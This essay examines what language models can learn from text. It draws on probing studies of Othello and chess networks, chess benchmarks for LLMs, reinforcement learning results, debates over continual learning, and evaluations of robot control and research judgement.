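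At each step of a game, the network produces hundreds of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program trained to read a particular fact from them. Li and colleagues saved the activations after each move in many games, paired them with the true contents of a square, and trained a probe to predict the contents. They then tested it on new games. Because a powerful enough probe might work out the board itself, they also trained probes on a network with random values. Those probes were wrong about 26% of the time, compared with less than 2% for probes on the trained network.

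Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that an even simpler probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the activations in the middle of a game until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. On average it made about 0.1 errors per position in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The internal representation of the board therefore helps determine which moves the network predicts.

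Adam Karvonen extended this to chess in 2024 with a network of about 50 million adjustable values, trained on millions of Lichess games written as lists of moves. More than 99% of its moves were legal, and simple probes identified the contents of more than 99% of the squares. When he removed a piece from the network's internal board, up to about 90% of its moves were legal on the edited board.

Karvonen's probes could also estimate how strong the players were. When he began games with 20 random moves, the network won only about 17% against a weak setting of Stockfish. It had learned to predict what people do, and people who get into such positions usually go on playing badly. He then shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with strong players, and the win rate rose to about 43%. The network had learned both weak and strong play from the game records, and the opening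 moves influenced which it produced.

These experiments show that predicting text can teach more than which words tend to follow which. They leave open whether the network follows anything like the rules in a rulebook, and Karvonen and others later found signs that the Othello network works out its board from many narrow rules of thumb, each about a few squares. Playing well also takes more than an accurate board. Ericsson and Harris's trainee could recall positions almost as well as a master but was still not good at chess.

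### A billion games

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a network with 210 million parameters trained on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Someone who played through a game every 15 minutes, 16 hours a day, would need about 46,000 years to finish them. The network reached a rating of about 1700 after the first 5% of the games and gained only about 140 points from the rest, ending at 1837. The network's ratings are on a scale where a deliberately weakened Stockfish is 2000, and are not federation or website ratings.

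Badanin tested other networks on the same scale, all without letting them search ahead.

| Network | Millions of values | Main material | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessGPT-base | 2,800 | Games, chess books, forum posts | 1731 |
| CHSM8 | 210 | Human games | 1837 |
| Karvonen's network | 51 | Human games | 1873 |
| Maia-3 | 79 | Human games | 2271 |
| DeepMind's small network | 9 | Stockfish's judgements of moves | 2403 |
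| DeepMind's medium network | 136 | Stockfish's judgements of moves | 2584 |

ChessGPT-base is the only one of these models trained on much prose, and CHSM8 scored 88% against it over 1,000 games in which a chess program restricted both to legal moves. This doesn't show that books and forum posts are useless for learning chess, because the models differed in other ways. ChessGPT-base is 13 times as large, which should have helped it, but CHSM8 learned from an enormous collection of games by fairly strong players, with the hurried moves at the end of many games cut off. CHSM8's input was also better suited to chess, because it received each move as a piece, a starting square and a destination, while a general language model receives notation in whatever fragments its vocabulary provides. A fair test of the prose would be to train two copies of one network on the same games and add the prose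 for only one of them.

The match also shows that a single rating can be unreliable. A gap of 106 points, 1837 against 1731, implies an expected score of about 65%, and CHSM8 scored far higher. It also scored 75% against Karvonen's network, which has the higher rating in the table, so a network that does well against Stockfish can still do badly against other networks.

Badanin also tested whether training on ordinary text helps a network learn chess. He gave several networks 55 minutes each to learn from game records. The best was a network trained from scratch with 26 million parameters, which predicted moves better than a language model with about 500 million parameters that had already read a large amount of ordinary text. But the language model was slower and got through only 29 million positions, compared with 429 million for the smaller network, so it may still have learned more from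 each game.

DeepMind's networks did best in the table. The smaller one took about 85% of the points against CHSM8, though it had less than a twentieth as many values. DeepMind's networks learned from Stockfish's estimates of how good the possible moves were, including how badly the alternatives would have turned out, which game records leave out.

### Chess books and written advice

Programs have made much less progress by learning from explanatory text. In *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)*, Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2023) collected 1,164 sentences about 91 games from *Chess Strategy* by the international master Edward Lasker. They picked out the sentences that discuss a move, labelled each by whether it presents the move as good, bad or neither, and trained language models to predict the labels. The best model scored 68% on a measure that penalises both missed sentences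 and false alarms. It predicts whether Lasker approves of a move but can't choose moves itself.

Part of the difficulty is that Lasker wrote for people who could look at a board. In one sentence he says that Black seems to have enough protection with a knight and a bishop, and leaves the reader to find the move. Other sentences discuss bad moves, which a program can mistake for recommendations. A year later, *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024) still described textbooks as an overlooked source for chess-learning programs.

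Written comments on individual moves are easier to use because each comment comes with its move. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro mention an earlier program that learned to judge moves from such comments and won 81% of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random and a program called DeepChess. But it also searched ahead, so the comments were not its only source of strength.

Advice can also help a program that already plays chess. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had two language models, OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss-120b, play out 100 Lichess puzzles with different kinds of help. The most detailed was Stockfish's plan as raw data, which gave the best answer to each of the opponent's three strongest replies at every turn. Another was an English description of the plan, and the least detailed was a list of the ideas involved, such as "fork". Because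 advice can look sound but cover only the expected line, the researchers tried up to three replies by the opponent at each turn and continued with the one the model handled worst.

The English descriptions improved the models' play, but less than the raw plan did, because they left out or blurred some of the variations. The names of the ideas alone hardly helped, which fits the view of the coach Willy Hendriks that weak players cannot use such labels. But gpt-oss-120b improved more when o3 expanded the names into descriptions for it, probably because o3 is the stronger player and could add some chess knowledge of its own.

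CHSM8 shows another limit of instructions. After further training on written descriptions of playing styles, it can follow requests about how to play. For example, it castled on the queen's side in 94% of games when asked to and in 13% otherwise. Requests to play strongly or weakly did not change its strength, because all the games in that training came from players rated at least 2200. A request to attack the king at all costs made it about 150 points weaker. The instructions affected which of the ways of playing it had learned from games the network used, but did not make it any better at them.

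### General-purpose models

Chess makes up a tiny part of a general-purpose language model's training text, and that part mixes records of moves with prose. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continued a text instead of holding a conversation. People who gave it the moves of an unfinished game were surprised that it played on like a decent club player. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1750. OpenAI's chat models, including the larger GPT-4, often made illegal moves before a game was over.

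Most models of that period were very weak. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their play against a program that moved at random. According to the project's leaderboard, most models in 2024 either failed to follow the instructions or shuffled pieces until the game reached its limit of 200 moves. The reasoning models of 2025, which write out their thinking before they answer, were much better at following instructions and winning. Even so, *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human players rated about 1100, and that some lost to random play.

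The best models have since passed that mark. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave these figures in mid-November 2026, when it did not yet list GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium reasoning | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
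| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 | 100% |
| Random mover | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |

The site's rough conversion to federation ratings is about 2130 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1760 for GPT-6 Astra and 1650 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are good club players' ratings, well short of a typical grandmaster's 2500 or more. The estimates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 rest on very few games. ChessBenchLLM calibrates its scale with Maia and other programs whose Lichess ratings are known. Its author expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

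Ratings from different tests are not interchangeable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, is rated 1587 on this leaderboard and 2071 in a test by researchers at Princeton University.

Language models still make illegal moves, though less often than they used to. ChessBenchLLM gives a model a second chance after an illegal move, and another illegal move loses the game. If Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2% of the time, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game is 1 − 0.982^40, or about 52%. For GPT-6 Astra it is about 18%. GPT-4's first attempts were illegal about 13% of the time, which is probably why its rating is 6, below that of a player that moves at random.

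### New puzzles and familiar ones

A model that has read millions of games and puzzles may have seen the test questions before. To try to avoid this, the research organisation Epoch AI generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move, for *Chess Puzzles* (2025). Each game starts with six random moves by each side, so it quickly leaves familiar openings, and the positions exclude obvious captures. The best model scored below 40% when the test was published in December 2025, before the release of any model in the upper part of the table above.

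Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. Two of them, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75% right. The others, rated 2265, 1700 and 2000 (the last on Chess.com), got 50%, 47% and 40%. These percentages are rough, because someone who gets 15 out of 20 right might have a long-run rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. That may be why the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035. AI models also scored about five percentage points lower on the sampled puzzles than on the full set. Ratings around 2000 represent years of play, so the test is hard for people too, at least when they spend only a few minutes on each puzzle.

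Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, argued against using puzzle scores as evidence of understanding. He built KinGPT, a network with only 25 million parameters, and trained it only on positions paired with their best moves, most of them from 13.3 million Lichess puzzles. He kept the test positions out of the training data. KinGPT found a correct move in 85% of positions from 300 checkmate puzzles, compared with 28% for ChessGPT-base, which has over 100 times as many parameters. It also found the best first move in about 70% of puzzles on 20 themes, compared with roughly half for C1, a 4-billion-parameter model that was trained on expert explanations and then with reinforcement learning.

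KinGPT cannot discuss chess or anything else, so a high puzzle score may reflect skill at only one kind of position. Tang concludes that chess-trained language models mostly match patterns. He could not use exactly the same puzzles as C1's developers, but the gap in scores is large. KinGPT had never seen the test positions, so it had not memorised them in the strict sense, but its skill may not carry over to other kinds of position. Badanin's matches support this for C1, which drew 12 and won none of its 1,000 games against the weakened Stockfish. Those who side with Silman would expect this of a player trained on puzzles.

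Tang also tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling the model a checkmate was available raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. In Tang's harder set, which included mates in two and three moves, the same hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%. A variant of KinGPT trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish games solved only 2% of the test positions and made a legal move in 28%. Tang suggests that learning from games may not be an efficient way to gain puzzle skill. But this variant had about 1/240 as many training positions, so the amount of data could explain the whole difference.

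He also let an ordinary language model with no special chess training try up to ten times, with a chess program rejecting bad moves and listing the legal alternatives. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, and legal responses rose from 19% to 95%. The feedback mostly helped the model to move legally. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because someone who picked ten different moves at random in a position with 35 legal moves would find the best one 29% of the time.

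### Playing and explaining

The strongest chess networks give no reasons for their moves, while general-purpose language models explain fluently but play at club level. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tried to combine strong play with explanation in a system called Queen. They connected Leela, a strong chess network trained on self-play games, to a small general language model with 3 billion parameters. The language model receives Leela's activations, much as a probe does, and turns them into sentences.

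The researchers trained the connection with questions in order of difficulty. Early questions were about which pieces stand on a file, and later ones were about what a piece could capture after several moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote example explanations for 15,000 positions. After that, Queen improved largely on its own. It proposed three moves and explained the position after each one. A second language model merged these into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out the bad explanations, and Queen trained on the rest. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess at fast time limits.

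The rating comes from 32 games. Badanin tested Queen over 200 games and rated it 2354 on his own scale. In his matches, 6% to 11% of Queen's answers were missing or illegal, so he had to make it choose again from the legal moves. By either rating, Queen plays much better than other language models that explain their moves.

Queen's explanations are weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61, although Queen's chess rating was over 600 points higher. Sol may have preferred explanations in its own style. But Bhaskar and colleagues accept that the gap is real, because merging Queen's earlier explanations cannot teach it to name an idea that none of them mentions. Sol roughly resembles Farkas's ski instructor Pat, who can explain stunts better than he can perform them.

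People can sometimes learn from a strong chess network's moves without a written explanation. Lisa Schut and colleagues picked out ideas in AlphaZero's play that were rare in human games and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters tried the positions, studied AlphaZero's moves with no text explaining the ideas, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had four players and no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from warming up.

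### Text, format and the amount of chess

A general-purpose model could play chess badly because text is a poor way to learn the game, because of the form in which it receives the board, or because little of its training was about chess. Text in the broad sense is enough to learn chess at least up to a good club level. Karvonen's network and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct both learned from written records of games, without seeing a board or playing an opponent.

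The format does cause trouble. The usual notation for a position lists the board row by row and replaces runs of empty squares with a digit, so adjacent squares can be far apart in the text. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces, the rating of their early version fell from 1782 to 514, the same as a model that lost all 32 of its games. But Leela is a very strong player, so the change removed much chess knowledge as well as the convenient format. KinGPT, which reads the usual notation one character at a time, still learned it from 13 million puzzles and made a legal move in 99.5% of Tang's positions.

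The amount of chess in training matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, specifically on chess, and it performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. Little is known about what the big models were trained on. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4's pretraining data included game scores, but only from players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar scores, its strength is less mysterious, since it had practised continuing them.

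GPT-4 had also read such scores, and the chat format may be part of the reason it played so badly. A conversation about a game looks nothing like the scores in the pretraining data. In 2024, the blogger Dynomight found that GPT-4o played much better when it had to write out the whole game so far before choosing a move. GPT-4's later training as an assistant may also have weakened the skill. In either case, a bad first attempt in conversation can lead people to underestimate what a model learned from reading.

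Models play better chess when they can reason for longer. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, is rated 328 with minimal reasoning, 649 with a little and 1866 with a medium amount. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes the success of the Gemini 3 models to pattern recognition and intuition, citing their written reasoning about king safety and pawn structure. The ratings suggest that working through moves step by step also contributed a great deal. The written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model chose its move because, as Tang points out, models sometimes do just as well when researchers replace their reasoning with nonsense.

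The models also provide little evidence of what explanatory text alone could teach. Ten thousand chess books of 80,000 words each would contain 800 million words, about 1% as many as the 71 billion moves that CHSM8 was trained on, and a large share of those words would themselves be moves.

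## What language models' abilities show about learning from text

Chess is one game, but people draw a much broader conclusion from language models. The argument goes like this:

1. Language models learned what they know from text.
2. They do work that people learn through experience, such as programming.
3. So text is enough to teach that work.

The argument was at its strongest in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, with no reinforcement learning. When its prompt included a few dozen worked sums, GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The researchers searched its training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so it cannot simply have remembered the answers. Children usually need many exercises to get this far.

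Step 1 does not describe current models, because they have also had a great deal of training by trial and error, and many have learned from pictures. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, calls agents like Claude "LLMs" but notes that they now handle more than language. Tests with robots show that Step 2 is true of some work but not all.

Step 3 also leaves out how much text language models learn from. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 12 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 270,000 years to read that much. Even if a network can learn a trade from text alone, a person with a shelf of manuals may not be able to.

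### Is pretraining reading or practice?

Suppose that the training text includes a recipe that tells the cook to whisk egg whites until they form peaks, and that the network has got as far as "form". It gives every possible next word a score. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The training procedure then works out what the guess cost:

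cost = −ln(probability of the word that actually came next)

The next word is "peaks". If the network assigned it a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. A probability of 0.3 would give a loss of 1.20, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. To reduce the loss, the procedure raises the score of "peaks" in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. Here are the results for a network that has a vocabulary of only three words, with a step size of 1.

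| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| peaks | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.30 |
| foam | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.37 |
| bubbles | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.33 |

One adjustment has cut the loss from 2.30 to 1.20. A real network has tens of thousands of candidates. Training also changes the values inside the network that produce the scores, but by much smaller amounts, because the same values must work for every other sentence.

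Training a language model on text is closer to practice than to ordinary reading. A person can skim a page without committing to a guess about what comes next, but the network has to guess every word and is corrected each time. The nearest human equivalent is a chess player who covers up a master's move, decides what to play, and then looks at what the master played.

The guess doesn't affect what comes next, though. If the chess player picks a losing move, the master's game continues as it was played. A network that guesses "foam" never sees a flat meringue, because the recipe continues with the author's words. So pretraining gives a network little experience of recovering from its own mistakes. The same problem arose in the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network to steer a van from recordings of a person driving. The person stayed in the middle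 of the road, so the recordings had no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau had to create some by shifting the pictures sideways.

Small errors add up over a long task. If an imitator has a 1% chance at each step of ending up in a situation its training never covered, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After that, it has less relevant training to draw on, so its next error is more likely.

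The correction can also be wrong, because it is based on what somebody wrote. If a pupil wrote that 7 × 8 = 54, training makes 54 a little more probable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar point in a 2025 interview. He said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an agent needs to predict what will happen. This is only partly right, because some text records what happened. Programmers post error messages under the code that caused them, and chemists write down temperatures and yields. A network that learns to predict an error message is learning what a computer does, but only in the cases that somebody reported.

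I would put it this way: pretraining is a network's own practice at predicting text, and its reading about everything else.

When a job produces text, such as a translated letter or a program, predicting a good practitioner's next word is almost the same as doing the job, but without the consequences. This isn't true of physical tasks such as whisking egg whites.

### Learning by trial and error

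Once a model can write plausible solutions, developers can make it practise. Suppose they have it write eight solutions to a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check, and two are right. If a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 2/8, or 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. In the simplest version of the method, training makes every step of the right solutions more probable in proportion to 0.75, and every step of the wrong ones less probable in proportion to 0.25. Nobody shows the model a correct solution during this practice. A bad step in a solution that still reaches the right answer gets the same credit as the good steps, so the method needs many attempts.

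The same procedure works wherever something can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an agent booked a room on a website. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* gives a short history of the field, in which developers first scaled up on text scraped from the web, then chose the text more carefully, and finally added trial and error in environments built for the purpose.

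A few tests have compared models before and after this later training, which separates its contribution from that of the text. In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. It averaged 73.7% straight after pretraining and 74.0% after reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. Nearly everything GPT-4 knew for these exams came from pretraining, and the later training mainly changed how it responded to users.

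Rewarding correct answers does much more. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a model straight from pretraining and trained it only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether such training teaches anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning were well ahead on a single attempt, but models without it caught up and passed them when given enough attempts.

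On this evidence, models often had the ability after pretraining but seldom showed it. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred, and practice makes it succeed regularly. The test somewhat overstates models' ability before practice, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a hundred random guesses would hit the answer about 10% of the time. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also reported that much longer training let a model solve kinds of puzzle that it had previously failed, however many attempts it got.

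DeepSeek also compared practice with reading about practice. It trained one copy of a pretrained model with 32 billion adjustable values by reinforcement learning, and that copy scored 47% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. It trained another copy to predict about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions written by its much larger model, and that copy scored 73%. For a model of this size, studying a stronger model's records worked better than practising. But the larger model had practised first, much as Ryle's anglers had to fish before Izaak Walton could write about fishing.

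### The case that experience is indispensable

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, think that learning from people's writing is reaching its limit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitating people is enough for competence at many things, but argue that it limits how far a system can go. Discoveries that nobody has made are not in the text, and in mathematics, programming and science, they say, most of the writing that could improve a strong system is already used up or soon will be.

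Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones. The example supports their view of the highest level of skill, but the program still started from human proofs, and very few jobs have a comparable way to check results automatically.

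Silver and Sutton propose taking feedback from the world wherever possible. For example, if an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, a system that learns from the ratings cannot find a better cake than the expert can imagine. It can if people eat the cakes and say whether they liked them. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first kind of explanation to the second by making predictions and running experiments.

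This is a good argument that somebody has to run the experiments, but a weaker one about any particular learner, because a student today can read about the experiments and ignore the spirits.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more concerned with ordinary jobs. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. He argues that no instructions would let a student taught this way play Charlie Parker. He thinks users face the same problem with language models, which start each session without what they learned in the last one. After spending over a hundred hours on tools for his own work, such as tidying transcripts, he rated the models 5 out of 10, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things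 over time.

He repeated the argument in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, using the example of an endless queue of students. However long the queue, he says, the last student will not play proficiently on her first try. This is very plausible as a claim about first attempts, after reading explanatory text, at a skill that depends on breath and lips.

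Unlike a child who has never held a saxophone, a new session of a language model starts with everything the network gained from pretraining and reinforcement learning. A closer comparison would be a series of professional clarinettists learning the saxophone. One of them might make fair progress with a colleague's notes. Patel's own experience fits this. When he wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. The model could use his corrections, which were records of practice, but it lost them when the session ended.

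Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the more radical claim that notes are not enough even for a model that starts with a great deal of knowledge. He imagines training a network to imitate another program while that program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. The original program improves because its internal values change over a million steps, whereas the imitator's values are fixed once its training ends. Byrnes expects the imitator to copy the play it has seen but not to keep improving as the original would.

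Byrnes also proposes a test, which nobody has run, in which researchers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read during a session. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A network works through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, so it can take only a limited number of these steps at a time. Its weights also stay the same from one word to the next, whereas a human student who spent weeks on the books would change as she read.

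Byrnes's critics answer that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, so it can take as many steps as it needs. He replies that these notes are like extra pages of a textbook, and that the network is no better equipped to understand them.

The closest test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. When translating into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0. Google reported in 2024 that a model able to take in the whole book at once did about as well as the person at translating into Kalamang.

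So a network with fixed weights can learn something new from a book. But Seth Aycock and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences with their translations, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. Pretraining had also already taught the models what verbs and suffixes are. Linear algebra would be harder for a model whose pretraining hadn't covered its basic ideas, so Byrnes's prediction remains open.

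### Replies from Lambert and Greenblatt

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Patel is wrong to expect models to learn as people do. He argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the problem is mostly one of supplying information, because hardly anybody has put everything relevant to their job into a form a model can read. By one model's estimate, all of Lambert's posts would come to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which some models could already take in at once, but he had never tried giving them to one. He expects models with more context and better memory to become indistinguishable from systems that learn continually.

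*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a version of this in which the model ends each task by writing short notes that every later session will read, and longer documents that a session can look up. Suppose a model can take in a million pieces of text at once and keeps half of that free for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 pieces of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then, the essay argues, a newer model may be available to compress them. Developers could also train models to write better notes by scoring how well a second session does with the notes from the first. The essay presents this as a sketch, and the notes could be misleading, as were the lessons that models wrote themselves in the experiments with new games.

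Lambert also limits his claim. He thinks that harder work, such as new biological research, requires behaviour that models have to learn from scratch, since the internet contains no large record of it. His and Sutton's views on this are closer than their rhetoric suggests.

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of Patel's essay but disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike the deliberate way people learn. Greenblatt thinks that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. A model that needs a thousand times as many attempts as an apprentice may still be worth training, because every copy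 of it will have the skill.

### Learning that lasts

Patel wants continual learning, which Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia. The amnesic patient H.M. was in some ways better off, because practice could still improve his skills, whereas repeated attempts at a task leave a released model's network unchanged.

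Developers could keep training a model on each day's work, but new training tends to damage old skills. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then taught it to add 2. The network quickly lost most of what it had learned about adding 1. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a survey from early 2026, this "catastrophic forgetting" still affects large language models.

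The usual workaround is to freeze the original values and train a small addition to them. If one layer of a network is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 values, or 16 million in all, low-rank adaptation adds to it the product of two thin grids, one of 4,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,000. Training changes only the 64,000 values in the thin grids, which is 0.4% of the number in the original grid. The method works well for small adjustments but poorly for large changes of skill.

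In February 2026 the company Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces an addition of this kind, with no further training. This is close to the ability that Anderson removed from his theory because he judged it too powerful to be human. Machines don't necessarily have the same limits as people, but an addition that stores a document's facts may still fall well short of a new skill.

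Google has tried changing the network's design. Its late 2024 Titans system has a small memory that updates during use when something surprising happens, while the main network stays fixed. Its November 2025 Nested Learning work has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, loosely like the division of labour between parts of the brain. The Nested Learning model beat standard ones on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion adjustable values, far fewer than a leading model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. In his view, a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was solving. Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come in 2026.

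### A robot that reads its own notes

An experiment with a robot closely resembles Patel's music lessons. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in a row and could save notes and computer code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, starting each with only the saved files.

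The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model finished with even one item of laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

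Each new session played the right tune on its first try after reading notes from an earlier one, which Patel's students could not do. Pressing the keys of a toy piano is much easier than getting a note out of a saxophone, but another reason may be that the notes could include code. A human student who reads about finger positions still has to learn to move her fingers, while a model whose notes contain a working program for pressing a key can run it without further practice. Pavese's account of practical knowledge, as instructions that the learner can already execute, fits this case better than it fits most human learning.

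The score does not show how much of the skill came from the five practice episodes. Much of it clearly did not come from text, since the models had also learned from images and practised a great deal on computers. Performance also depends on how a model is connected to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate controller that could already move the robot. Part of the skill in such a system comes from the controller, which acquired it by other means.

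Until recently, most robot programs learned from demonstrations. In 2023, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it on 130,000 examples of robots at work, so that it produced movements instead of words (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra could specify the positions of a robot's gripper directly, and briefly topped a robotics ranking ahead of specialised systems. But it stopped for seconds at a time to work out its next move, which is far too slow for most physical jobs. By November 2026, language models held first and second place on the index of robot skill in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

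Some of the remaining failures look like missing knowledge, and others like missing skill. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. That instruction was enough because the model could already do the rest. But on tasks such as opening doors and pouring, all four general models in the test did worse than a program built for robots, although they beat such programs at following instructions.

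The same test showed how much a model relies on a record of its own attempts. With the record, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts. Without it, the model succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

### Choosing experiments

Judging which experiment to run next is a standard example of a skill researchers learn through practice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement in language models on eight AI research problems. The model being tested could describe experiments and interpret the results, but a second model, the same in every run, wrote all the code. Each run had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

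For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

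Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and kept them secret, so the models cannot have read the solutions. It is still unclear where the models' judgement came from. Papers and online discussions contain a lot of advice about experiments, developers may have trained the models on similar research tasks, and the models learned from results during each run. The experts also combined reading with practice, since each had years of research experience and spent between 4 and 16 hours reading about the field before starting.

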